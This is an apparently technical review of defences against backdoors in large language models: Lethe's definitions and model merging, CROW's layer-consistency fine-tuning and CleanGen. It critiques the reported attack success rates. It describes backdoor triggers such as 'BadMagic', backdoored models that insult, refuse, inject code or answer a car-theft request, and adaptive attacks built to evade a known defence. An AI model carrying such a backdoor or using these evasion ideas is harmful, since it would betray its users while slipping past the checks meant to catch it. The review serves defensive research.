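The defender cannot tell which prompts contain a trigger, so GPT-3.5 has to rewrite the evidence for all of them. On most ordinary prompts the first answer is acceptable, and the rewritten evidence contradicts it. If evidence changed the model's answers as easily as it changed Llama2-7B's on PopQA, the defence would make the model less accurate on ordinary prompts. In the 2024 chat tests, evidence alone changed clean accuracy by no more than four points, so either the contradictions had little effect or the defence rarely used them. Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for the two ways of producing evidence.

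The second way is for cases where the backdoored model gives no useful evidence, which Chen and colleagues found could happen on classification tasks. The TextRank algorithm picks keywords from the prompt, and GPT-3.5 explains them. These explanations do not have to contradict anything.

TextRank treats each word as a point in a network and links words that appear next to or near each other. Every word starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm repeatedly updates the weights:

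$$w_i \leftarrow (1-d) + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{w_j}{n_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, the sum runs over every word $j$ that links to it, and $n_j$ is the number of outgoing links from word $j$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. A word has a high weight if it has links from words that have high weights and few other outgoing links. The updates stop when the weights settle, and words with weights above a chosen threshold become keywords.

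The *Lethe* paper illustrates the process with the tweet "I feel so relaxed and happy when I'm in the water frankly". To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the trigger word "frankly" and the function words, and link each remaining word to its neighbours in both directions:

$$\text{feel} \;-\; \text{relaxed} \;-\; \text{happy} \;-\; \text{water}$$

After one update, the two end words have a weight of $0.15 + 0.85\times\tfrac12 = 0.575$, and the two middle words have $0.15 + 0.85\times(1+\tfrac12) = 1.425$. The weights settle at about 0.70 for the end words and 1.30 for the middle words. With a threshold of 1, the keywords are "relaxed" and "happy", as in the paper's illustration. The prompt then contains the labelling instruction, the tweet, and notes that "relaxed" indicates calmness and "happy" a positive emotion. The model should answer "joy".

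This example is an unlucky illustration of the defence because "joy" is also the attacker's target label in the CBA tests on this dataset, so a model with a working backdoor would give the same answer. As the arithmetic shows, TextRank uses only the positions of words, so it doesn't measure whether a word matters to the task or is a trigger.

The defence uses GPT-3.5, so the outside model could be responsible for the results. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 directly on the tasks and found that the defended models had higher clean accuracy, by 31.39 points on Emotion and 11 points on chat. The defended models evidently weren't just copying GPT-3.5, though unlike GPT-3.5 they had training examples from Emotion.

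### Definitions instead of contradictions

LETHE adds dictionary definitions to the prompt instead of contradictory evidence. It still picks keywords with TextRank, but it looks up their meanings in WordNet, a human-edited dictionary database of English. The definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Chen and colleagues argue that definitions are neutral and relevant, so adding them shouldn't change what the prompt means. This version also needs no outside language model.

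It isn't clear where in the prompt the definitions go, because the main formula in the *Lethe* paper puts them before the user's text and the algorithm puts them after it. Order can matter a good deal. On PopQA, Xie and colleagues found that Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first.

Chen and colleagues tested whether neutral definitions are the right kind of text by comparing them with two alternatives on Llama-2, without merging. The alternatives were a string of random tokens and a gloomy sentence about a cup of coffee going cold while it waits for someone who never comes. The undefended figures below come from the main tests on Emotion. Each cell gives ASR first and clean accuracy second.

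| Attack | No defence | Random tokens | Coffee sentence | Neutral definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 93.5% | 99.7% / 92.8% | 98.2% / 94.0% |
| BadEdit | 100% / 73.5% | 98.2% / 65.0% | 96.5% / 63.9% | 93.8% / 76.0% |
| ROME | 99.0% / 70.9% | 100% / 67.6% | 100% / 64.4% | 96.0% / 77.2% |

Neutral definitions did best on both measures for every attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that external evidence is effective because it is neutral and relevant, and that making the prompt longer isn't enough. The second conclusion seems right, but "effective" overstates the result, since 94–98% of attacks still work against this defence.

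The test also can't separate the effects of neutrality and relevance. The coffee sentence is both emotional and irrelevant to the tweets, and it was the same in every prompt, while the definitions varied with the text. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy to the sentence's emotional content, but random tokens, which have no such content, lowered it nearly as much on BadEdit. A fairer comparison would use emotional text about the subject of each tweet.

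The results help show whether a backdoor resembles a memorised fact. When a single irrelevant passage was added to PopQA questions, Llama2-7B gave its memorised answer in only 6.3% of cases and an irrelevant one in 92.4%. The coffee sentence, by contrast, barely affected CBA on a model of the same family. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the backdoor seems far harder to override than the memorised facts.

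### How much the evidence adds to merging

Both papers test merging and evidence separately as well as together. For CBA on GPT2-XL, with the SST-2 movie reviews, the results were as follows, again with ASR first:

| Version | No defence | Evidence alone | Merging alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% / 91.57% | 91.83% / 93.92% | 0.81% / 87.33% | 1.26% / 88.89% |
| LETHE | 100% / 91.6% | 91.8% / 93.9% | 3.8% / 87.3% | 3.6% / 90.0% |

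In the 2024 version, adding evidence to the prompt as well as merging raised the attack success rate (ASR) by less than half a point, which is probably not meaningful. Typically, evidence alone leaves the backdoor almost intact, and merging accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ASR.

Across the 50 classification tests in the *Lethe* paper, adding evidence alone lowered the attack success rate by about 6 points on average. The best result in its ablation tables was a drop from 99.7% to 84.9%, for the CBA attack on the original Llama with the Emotion dataset. The same attack still succeeded every time on DeepSeek-R1.

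Evidence looks more useful as an addition to merging. Merging alone left an average ASR of 4.3% in those 50 tests, and adding evidence reduced this to 2.7%. Much of this reduction came from a few cases, such as CBA on Llama-2 with Emotion, where the ASR fell from 12.9% to 3.1%. In the 40 tests from 2024, adding evidence reduced the average ASR by less, from 3.5% to 2.9%.

The earlier toy example of merging suggests why evidence might work better when combined with merging. In that example, the trigger adds 6 to the target answer's score and the prompt's content adds 4 to the right answer's. If definitions add another 0.5 to the right answer, the trigger still wins easily. After merging in equal shares, the trigger adds only 3. Most prompts then get the right answer without definitions, but the extra 0.5 can correct the answer for prompts whose content adds between 2.5 and 3. On this account,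 evidence helps only when the two scores are close, and merging brings them closer.

However, the later paper probably reuses the earlier paper's measurements for most of its evidence-alone figures. The earlier paper uses evidence generated by GPT-3.5 and the later one uses WordNet definitions, yet 39 of the 40 classification ASRs they have in common are identical after rounding, as are all 12 chat ASRs. Two of the three ASRs for neutral definitions in the comparison with the coffee sentence also match the 2024 figures. Two different kinds of text are unlikely to give the same results so consistently. If the measurements were reused, most of the later paper's evidence-alone figures reflect the effect of GPT-3.5's text and provide very little information about dictionary definitions.

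In a chat example from Chen and colleagues, adding evidence seems to succeed where merging alone fails. They asked DeepSeek-R1, backdoored with DTBA, which car is easiest to steal. The merged model answered with a list, but refused after they added definitions of "car" and "steal". The definition of "steal" may have helped by making it clearer that the request concerns a crime, which would help with harmful questions but not with a trigger that changes a harmless answer. In the full test of this attack on this model, the ASR was 17% with merging alone and 16% with merging and evidence together.

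Adding evidence can also reduce clean accuracy. For AutoPoison on DeepSeek-R1, the complete defence lowered clean accuracy to 79%, while merging alone kept it at 92% and brought the ASR to zero. The added evidence therefore caused nearly all of the accuracy loss and could not lower the ASR any further.

### Why it fails, and what an attacker can do

Chen and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the evidence failed to stop an attack. In seven, TextRank picked uninformative keywords, such as "really" and "feel". In five, the keywords were reasonable but WordNet supplied the wrong sense. For example, it defined "get" in a tweet about showing catalogues to homeowners as the return of a seemingly unreachable shot in a racket sport. Better software could fix both kinds of mistake.

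The other eight cases are more worrying because the backdoor worked even though the keywords and definitions were correct. Twenty cases are too few to estimate reliably how common this is, but they suggest that many attacks would still work even with a perfect dictionary lookup. One would expect this if the model has learned to ignore everything except the trigger.

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how LETHE chooses its definitions and prepares the backdoor with similar text containing the trigger. With CBA on Llama-2 and the Emotion dataset, the ASR after LETHE was 13.5%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary attack. They call the increase modest and say the defence is still effective overall.

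Most of that remaining effectiveness must come from merging, since evidence alone left 98.2% of even the ordinary attacks working, while merging alone left 12.9%. The figure for the adaptive attack is close to 12.9%, so the attacker may have cancelled the whole benefit of the evidence. Testing the adaptive attack against merging alone would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### Does it remove anything?

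In his published review of the 2024 paper, Gaolei Li objected that adding external evidence amounts to improving the prompt. He wrote that it might damage the trigger but cannot remove the backdoor from the model. He is right that the backdoor remains, because the evidence doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who runs the model without the added text gets the original backdoor back. "Damage" may also be too strong a word, because the trigger stays in the prompt word for word.

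Chen and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is generally weaker than merging, but defend it as a lightweight addition that needs no training and improves the combined result. Calling it lightweight is reasonable for LETHE, since a dictionary lookup takes little time and the definitions are short. For CBA on Emotion, running the test set took 13 minutes with LETHE and 14 with a fine-tuned model. The description fits the 2024 version less clearly, because its first way of producing evidence needs an extra answer from the suspect model and a call to GPT-3.5 for every prompt. It also sends text derived from the user's prompts to an outside company.

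People who can't merge models, for instance because they use a paid service that doesn't give them access to the weights, would have the most to gain from adding evidence to the prompt. But they would have to use evidence without merging, and it works worst that way.

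## Training the layers to stay consistent

CROW, which Min and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025, fine-tunes the suspect model on 100 clean examples. An extra term in the loss penalises large changes in a token's hidden state from one layer to the next. Unlike merging, which requires a trusted base model, CROW needs no second model. It also changes the weights, whereas adding evidence to prompts leaves the backdoor in them.

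The idea came from examining the hidden states of a backdoored Llama-2-7B. On ordinary prompts, a token's hidden states changed direction fairly smoothly from layer to layer. When the prompt contained the trigger, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers dropped unusually. Min and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the trigger disturbs the model's normal processing, and they reason that a model trained to avoid them should no longer respond to the trigger.

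This comparison required the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can't look for the drops or train the model on triggered prompts. CROW therefore creates its own disturbance by shifting the embeddings of clean prompts in a direction that makes consecutive layers less similar, and trains the model to stay consistent anyway. The procedure never uses the real trigger, so only tests can show whether a model that withstands the artificial disturbance also ignores the trigger.

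### The algorithm

Each training step begins with a small batch of clean prompts and answers. The model converts every token into an embedding, the vector $H_t^{(0)}$ that enters the first layer, and passes the embeddings through its $N$ layers as usual. CROW then computes the consistency loss from the hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T(N-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

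Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss is zero if no layer changes the direction of any token's vector, and it grows as the layers turn the vectors further.

Next, CROW looks for a change to the embeddings that would increase this loss. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, gives

$$G = \nabla_{H^{(0)}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

which contains one number for each coordinate of each embedding. A positive number means that increasing the coordinate would increase the loss. CROW keeps only the signs and moves every coordinate by the same amount, $\epsilon$:

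$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(G)$$

Researchers who attack image classifiers know this step as the fast gradient sign method. Suppose two coordinates are 0.30 and −0.20, with gradients of 0.002 and −0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they become 0.40 and −0.30, so both move by 0.1 even though one gradient is 250 times the size of the other. An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the whole vector moves a distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$, although Min and colleagues describe these shifts as small nudges.

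The perturbed embeddings then go through the model in a second forward pass. This produces a new set of hidden states and, by the same formula, a new consistency loss, $\mathcal{L}'_{\text{cons}}$. The first consistency loss served only to find the perturbation, and the second one enters the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{llm}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}'_{\text{cons}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{llm}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the clean answers. CROW updates the LoRA matrices to reduce the total loss, then computes a new perturbation for the next batch.

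The ordinary loss is needed because a model whose layers did nothing would have a perfect consistency loss but couldn't answer questions. Layers have to change the hidden states to do useful work, and the weight $\alpha$ determines how much change the training allows.

### The loss for one token and three layers

Take a single token with two-dimensional hidden states, which are $(1,0)$ after layer 1, $(4,3)$ after layer 2 and $(6,8)$ after layer 3. Their lengths are 1, 5 and 10. Three layers give two comparisons:

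$$\cos\big(H^{(2)},H^{(1)}\big)=\frac{4\cdot1+3\cdot0}{5\cdot1}=0.8 \qquad\qquad \cos\big(H^{(3)},H^{(2)}\big)=\frac{6\cdot4+8\cdot3}{10\cdot5}=0.96$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{(1-0.8)+(1-0.96)}{2}=0.12$$

The vector becomes ten times longer along the way, but this doesn't affect the loss because cosine similarity ignores length.

Suppose that the perturbation changes the state after layer 2 to $(0,5)$ and leaves the other two unchanged. The similarities fall to 0 and 0.8, and the loss rises to $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$. If the ordinary loss is 1.0, which corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 37%, the total is $1.0+5.5\times0.6=4.3$ for $\alpha=5.5$ and $7.6$ for $\alpha=11$. In both cases most of the total comes from inconsistency between layers, so the update will mainly reduce the inconsistency.

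A jump adds much less to the loss in a real model because the loss is an average. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a 50-token prompt gives $50\times31=1{,}550$ comparisons, and one token turning through a right angle between one pair of layers adds only about 0.0006. CROW therefore pushes every layer to change every token less, including on prompts where those changes are useful, rather than singling out sudden jumps of the kind seen on triggered prompts.

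### The recipe

Min and colleagues took their 100 clean examples from Alpaca, the same public dataset they had poisoned to create the backdoors. They trained with LoRA for five passes over these examples and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. They set $\alpha$ to 5.5 for most tests and to 11 for backdoors that make the model refuse. Each run took less than four minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. According to Kim and colleagues, who later used CROW as a comparison, each run makes 60 weight updates, with about eight examples per update.

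The extra forward pass and the gradient for the embeddings make each update slower than in plain fine-tuning. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports times on Llama-3-8B of 83 seconds for CROW and 49 seconds for fine-tuning. Both are short enough to be practical for almost anyone who can run the model.

The small dataset is an advantage over merging, which used 1,600 examples for the Emotion task. But merging needs its clean examples to train a second model on the task, whereas CROW aims to preserve the skills the user wants, which it assumes the suspect model already has.

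### What CROW removed and what it left

The main tests covered three chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B), the five data-poisoning attacks described earlier, and two target behaviours: the insult, which the paper calls sentiment steering, and the refusal. CROW brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in 26 of the 30 combinations.

On Llama-2-7B, CROW cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the insult backdoor triggered by the single word BadMagic (the BadNets attack) from 65.00% to 0.53%. Refusal backdoors were harder to remove. The five tested on this model had an average ASR of 84.09% before any repair (the paper prints 92.09%, which does not match its five individual figures). After CROW, the BadNets refusal backdoor still made the model refuse 19.63% of triggered prompts, compared with 98.45% after plain fine-tuning.

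The worst result was for CTBA, which requires three triggers at once and kept an ASR of 25.00% for refusals on Llama-2-13B. Its ASR fell to 2.38% on the 7B model, a figure the paper's text mistakenly attributes to the 13B model. BadNets showed the opposite pattern, with 19.63% on the 7B model and no more than 7.50% on the 13B model. The failures therefore weren't confined to one attack or model size, and a defender could not have predicted them. The two remaining results above 5% were 7.50% and 7.20%.

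Min and colleagues also tested code injection, using the BadNets attack on two coding models. They compared CROW with fine-tuning on clean data, pruning (which sets some weights to zero) and quantization (which stores the weights less precisely). Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR), then the MT-Bench score for answer quality (higher is better).

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | CROW |
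|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 63.41% / 3.00 | 3.07% / 4.76 | 33.02% / 2.99 | 33.33% / 2.98 | 0.87% / 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 72.97% / 3.18 | 9.92% / 4.83 | 72.41% / 3.33 | 73.53% / 3.26 | 2.99% / 4.53 |

CROW has the lowest ASR on both models, but fine-tuning achieves most of the same reduction and produces models that give better answers. On CodeLlama-7B, CROW's ASR is 2.2 percentage points lower than fine-tuning's, but its MT-Bench score is also 0.81 points lower. Coding is only one of the eight question categories in MT-Bench, so the scores are a weak measure of how well the repaired models write programs.

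The triggers in these tests are fixed words and phrases. The paper also tests semantic triggers, where the meaning of the prompt activates the backdoor, and concludes that CROW works across different kinds of trigger. Semantic triggers matter because they may disturb the hidden states less abruptly than a strange word does. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, suggest that semantic triggers spread the signal across the prompt and produce more diffuse internal representations, which could make the backdoor harder to remove. They tried CROW and one other defence on such backdoors. Both could weaken the backdoors, but either reduced answer quality considerably or required considerable computation.

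Min and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CROW against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade a known defence, and that an attacker might train a backdoor to cause less disruption between layers. The consistency loss is public and easy to compute, so an attacker could add it to the training that plants the backdoor. Because the attacker knows the trigger, they could apply the loss to prompts that contain it, which the defender never sees.

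### The cost in answer quality

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Min and colleagues say that the repaired models' helpfulness on everyday tasks "stays intact". The MT-Bench scores support this only in part. These are the averages over the five attacks:

| Model and target behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
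| Llama-2-13B, insult | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

CROW raised the average score of every model trained to insult. It had room to do so because the attack had badly damaged these models. After the MTBA attack, Llama-2-7B scored 1.00, so it was nearly useless even on prompts without a trigger. A real attacker would be unlikely to release such a model, since anyone who tried it would notice that something was wrong. Fine-tuning raised the model's score to 5.15, and CROW raised it to 3.89.

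The refusal models are a better test of whether CROW preserves ordinary behaviour because they worked reasonably well beforehand. CROW lowered the score in all 15 tests of these models, by an average of 0.20 points on Llama-2-7B, 0.43 on Llama-2-13B and 0.64 on Mistral-7B. These losses are moderate, and many users would accept them to remove a backdoor, but they show that CROW does not leave ordinary behaviour fully intact.

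Fine-tuning scored higher than CROW in all 30 tests and also in both code-injection tests. The largest average gap was 1.50 points, for insults on Llama-2-7B. Comparing CROW with the undefended model hides this, because the improvements appear to be due to CROW when ordinary training on clean examples would have produced larger ones.

Fine-tuning is still not the better defence overall, since it left the BadNets refusal backdoor almost intact on both Llama models. CROW reduces quality somewhat every time, but that loss is worthwhile when fine-tuning would have failed.

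### How CROW compares with CleanGen

CleanGen, the run-time defence described earlier, avoids much of this loss in quality but makes other demands. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, have the suspect model write four tokens at a time, and then compute a suspicion score for each token $x_t$:

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

The score is the suspect model's probability for the token divided by the reference model's. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and everything after it, then inserts the reference model's choice. Suppose the suspect model gives the first word of an insult a probability of 0.9. If the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 90 and CleanGen replaces the word, but if it gives 0.1, the score is 9 and the word stays.

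A probability can't exceed 1, so CleanGen never replaces a token that the reference model gives a probability above 5%. CleanGen works well for outputs that a normal model would almost never write, such as an insult or the "pwned" line. It may work less well for a polite refusal, because a normal model uses the same words all the time.

In the CleanGen tests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 45% to 0% for code injection and from 35% to 2% for a topic trigger that steers sentiment. Across five attacks, the MT-Bench score never dropped by more than 0.04, because CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on ordinary prompts. CROW's average drops in MT-Bench score on the refusal models were at least five times as large.

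The reference model must use the same tokenizer as the suspect model, so that both divide text into tokens the same way. CleanGen's developers fine-tuned their reference model on 2,000 examples. With CleanGen, generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. This slowdown recurs with every query because CleanGen doesn't repair the weights, whereas a defender who uses CROW trains the model once and can pass on the repaired version.

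The ASRs in the two papers are not directly comparable. The two groups used different models and got very different results from the same simple baseline, fine-tuning. It lowered the ASR for code injection only from 45% to 38% in the CleanGen tests, but from 63.41% to 3.07% in the tests by Min and colleagues. The backdoors in the CleanGen tests were evidently harder to remove by training, and CROW might also have done worse on them.

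### Varying the two settings

Min and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ on one case, code injection on CodeLlama-7B. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1, they found:

| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 4.35% | 1.61% | 0.87% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MT-Bench | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.23 |

A larger $\alpha$ removes more of the backdoor, and above 5.5 it begins to reduce answer quality. With $\alpha$ fixed at 5.5, changing the size of the perturbation had less effect:

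| $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.87% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MT-Bench | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.89 |

They recommend 0.1, although on these figures any of the larger values removes the backdoor completely and costs at most 0.12 points.

At the lowest value of $\alpha$, 0.5, CROW scored 3.93 on MT-Bench with an ASR of 4.35%, worse on both measures than ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 4.76 with an ASR of 3.07%. This is puzzling because the total loss approaches that of fine-tuning as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so the two results should be close. Either a light consistency penalty causes nearly all the damage to quality, or the two runs differed in some other training setting. If they did, part of the quality gap between CROW and fine-tuning is unrelated to consistency, and a better-tuned version of CROW might recover it.

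They also tried replacing cosine similarity with KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, so each hidden state must first be turned into a distribution. With $\alpha=1$, KL divergence removed the backdoor entirely, but the model scored 3.66 on MT-Bench. With $\alpha=5.5$, it scored only 3.29. They chose cosine similarity for the main tests because it preserved more of the model's quality and needed less computation.

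Sweeps on code injection are not very informative, because plain fine-tuning nearly removes this backdoor by itself and so almost any setting looks good. The paper does not give a similar sweep for the refusal backdoors that survived at 19.63% and 25.00%, where the choice of $\alpha$ would matter most.

### Choosing α without knowing the backdoor

The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but its settings in these tests depended on the target behaviour. Min and colleagues used $\alpha=11$ for refusal backdoors and 5.5 for the others, which they could do because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender with a suspect model doesn't know whether its hidden behaviour is an insult, a refusal or a line of malicious code, so can't know which value to use.

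The paper is inconsistent about how sensitive CROW is to $\alpha$. It describes CROW as robust to a range of $\alpha$ values when discussing the sweep, but its list of limitations says that $\alpha$ "requires careful tuning" and suggests that future versions could adjust it automatically to the task or the data. The sweep supports the claim of robustness for one easy backdoor, but the use of two different $\alpha$ values suggests that the need for careful tuning is closer to the truth in general.

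The published results may not depend on the larger value of $\alpha$, since Kim and colleagues found that the released code uses 5.5 for both insults and refusals. The quality scores weakly suggest the same. Raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 on CodeLlama-7B lowered the quality score by 0.72 points, so if the refusal results had used 11, CROW would probably have fallen further behind fine-tuning on refusals than on insults. It fell behind by less on all three chat models, but the insult models were so badly damaged to begin with that this comparison can't settle the question. If 5.5 did produce all the results, the defender has one less decision to make, but the higher value remains untested on the two backdoors that survived best.

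Huo and colleagues, including Yige Li, who also co-authored the CROW paper, applied CROW with $\alpha=5.5$ to backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell only from 76.77% to 74.55%. A larger $\alpha$ might have helped, or CROW might not work on these backdoors at any setting, since fine-tuning and pruning also failed on them.

Harmful requests may call for a larger $\alpha$, although the evidence comes from a model without a backdoor. Min and colleagues attacked an ordinary Llama-2-7B with nanoGCG, a program that searches for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 63% of the time without CROW, 60% with $\alpha=1$, 41.67% with $\alpha=5.5$ and 29% with $\alpha=11$. On this task, protection was still improving at the highest value they tried, well above the value at which CodeLlama's answers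 had started to get worse.

A defender can test answer quality on ordinary prompts but can't measure the ASR without the trigger. The sensible policy is probably to increase $\alpha$ until the answers become noticeably worse, then lower it slightly. On CodeLlama-7B, that would have led to a value of about 5.5 and an almost complete repair. On Llama-2-7B with the refusal backdoor, the same policy could leave the backdoor working on one in five triggered prompts without the defender noticing.

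## Why consistent layers should block a trigger

A defender who can't measure the ASR has to judge CROW partly by whether there is good reason to expect it to work on an unknown backdoor. Min and colleagues treat a trigger as a small change to the input that grows as it passes through the layers, and they argue that CROW stops this growth. In their summary, the loss makes each layer "behave almost isometrically, starving hidden triggers of the amplification they need". An isometry preserves distances, so two inputs that start close together stay close together.

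### The amplification argument

Write $\delta^{(l)}$ for the difference that a trigger makes to the hidden states after layer $l$, and suppose that no layer multiplies a difference by more than $K$. After $N$ layers,

$$\lVert\delta^{(N)}\rVert \le K^N\,\lVert\delta^{(0)}\rVert$$

Small changes in $K$ have a large effect because the factors multiply. Over the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the difference can grow up to about 21-fold with $K=1.1$, but only about 1.4-fold with $K=1.01$.

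The consistency loss doesn't mention $K$. The link between them is that if two consecutive hidden states have the same length $c$, the distance between them depends only on their cosine similarity:

$$\lVert H^{(l)}-H^{(l-1)}\rVert^2 = 2c^2\big(1-\cos(H^{(l)},H^{(l-1)})\big)$$

When the similarity is close to 1, the layer has barely moved the vector. The layer then looks much like the identity map, which leaves every vector unchanged and has $K=1$.

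Even if every step held, $K=1$ would preserve the trigger's effect without shrinking it. It would also treat ordinary words the same way. Changing "France" to "Japan" in a question about capitals changes only one word, but the model has to give a different answer. The argument therefore also has to assume that a backdoor depends on amplification more than ordinary language does. This doesn't follow from the arithmetic, though the drops in similarity that Min and colleagues saw on triggered prompts are evidence for it.

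### Why similar hidden states don't limit amplification

A layer can stay close to the identity and still amplify small differences. Take the one-dimensional function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The function $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never changes a number by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which reaches 11. Two nearby inputs can therefore end up nearly 11 times as far apart.

A backdoor poses a more serious version of this problem. A layer could leave the hidden states of every clean prompt almost unchanged and change only those of triggered prompts. The loss on 100 clean examples would then be close to zero, even with the backdoor intact. CROW's perturbation is meant to prevent this by requiring the model to be consistent in a wider region around the clean prompts, but the real trigger may lie outside it.

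The loss also misses some ways a difference can grow. Its first comparison is between layers 1 and 2, so it places no penalty on what layer 1 does to the embeddings. It also compares each token only with itself one layer earlier, although attention lets a trigger affect all later tokens. If a difference in one token spreads at full size to 49 others, the total difference grows by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, even though no single token's difference has grown.

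Another difficulty is that the distance formula above requires hidden states to keep nearly the same length from layer to layer. In Llama-style models they don't. Each layer adds its output to a running total:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathcal{F}_l\big(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the layer's computation and Norm rescales its input to a standard size. The total gets longer as more layers add to it, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after $L$ layers has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. The paper also finds growing hidden states in real models, and *LayerRoPE* (2026), which uses Llama-2-7B as an example, treats the growth as a general feature of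 this design.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss doesn't measure this growth. For example, a layer that multiplies every hidden state by 1.1 has a consistency loss of zero, yet 32 such layers would enlarge every difference 21-fold, which is the growth CROW is supposed to prevent.

This uniform growth may be harmless, because the trigger's effect and the rest of the hidden state grow together. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each layer normalises its input, so what it computes depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length. This suggests restating the argument in terms of angles. If no layer turns a hidden state by more than $\varphi$, the final angle between the clean and triggered states is at most their angle after layer 1 plus $62\varphi$, because each state can turn by up to $31\varphi$ over the remaining 31 layers.

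That version is valid, but useful only if the turns are tiny. A cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a turn of about 8 degrees, and 31 such turns could add up to 251 degrees. To keep the total below 10 degrees, the turns would have to average less than a third of a degree, which means a similarity of about 0.99998. A working model can't keep its turns that small, because it has to turn a vector that represents the current word into one that predicts the next. CROW therefore has no guarantee of this kind, and the explanation depends on experiments for support.

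### How the perturbation compares with a real word

The amplification argument starts from a small change to the input, but CROW's artificial change is probably not small, since it moves each embedding a distance of 6.4 when $\epsilon=0.1$. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained Llama-2-7B to resist harmful requests using perturbations no longer than 5% of the average embedding's length. For CROW's shift to stay within 5%, the average embedding would need a length of at least 128, with typical entries of about 2 or more.

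Real entries are probably far smaller. Developers usually start training with embedding entries of around 0.02, which gives a vector of 4,096 entries a length of about 1.3. If Llama-2-7B's embeddings are still near that scale, CROW's shift is about five times as long as the embedding it moves.

Two other comparisons also make 0.1 look large. *NEFTune* (2023) improves instruction training for models such as LLaMA-2 by adding random noise of at most $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$ to each embedding coordinate, where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ the number of coordinates and $\alpha$ a setting unrelated to CROW's. With $\alpha=5$ and a 50-token prompt, the limit is 0.011, about a ninth of CROW's $\epsilon$. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each token's embedding is from its nearest neighbour in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. For the median token, the largest difference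 in any coordinate is 0.106. A shift of 0.1 per coordinate is enough to turn more than a quarter of BERT-tiny's tokens into a different token.

If the shift is much larger than the embeddings, that would explain why raising $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1.0 made so little difference in the tests on CodeLlama. The first layer normalises its input, so once the perturbation dominates the direction of the vector, making it larger changes little. A shift that large would also undermine the reason for using the signs of the gradient, which give the most disruptive direction only if the loss is roughly linear over the whole step. That is unlikely for a step this long.

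A large perturbation isn't necessarily bad for the defence, because a real trigger isn't a small change either. Inserting "BadMagic" adds tokens that have no counterpart in the clean prompt and moves all the later tokens along. A model trained only against tiny shifts might be poorly prepared for that. But CROW's perturbation is a different kind of change, since it shifts every token's embedding and adds no tokens. The perturbed embeddings are also used only in the consistency loss, which the model can satisfy by keeping its hidden states steady across layers, without learning to give the right answer when its input is disturbed.

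### What happens when parts of CROW are missing

Min and colleagues tested the components separately on one of the harder cases, the Llama-2-7B model that refuses when the prompt contains BadMagic. The figure for plain fine-tuning comes from their main tests of the same backdoor.

| Training on clean examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 94.50% |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.45% |
| Consistency at the embeddings only | 98.00% |
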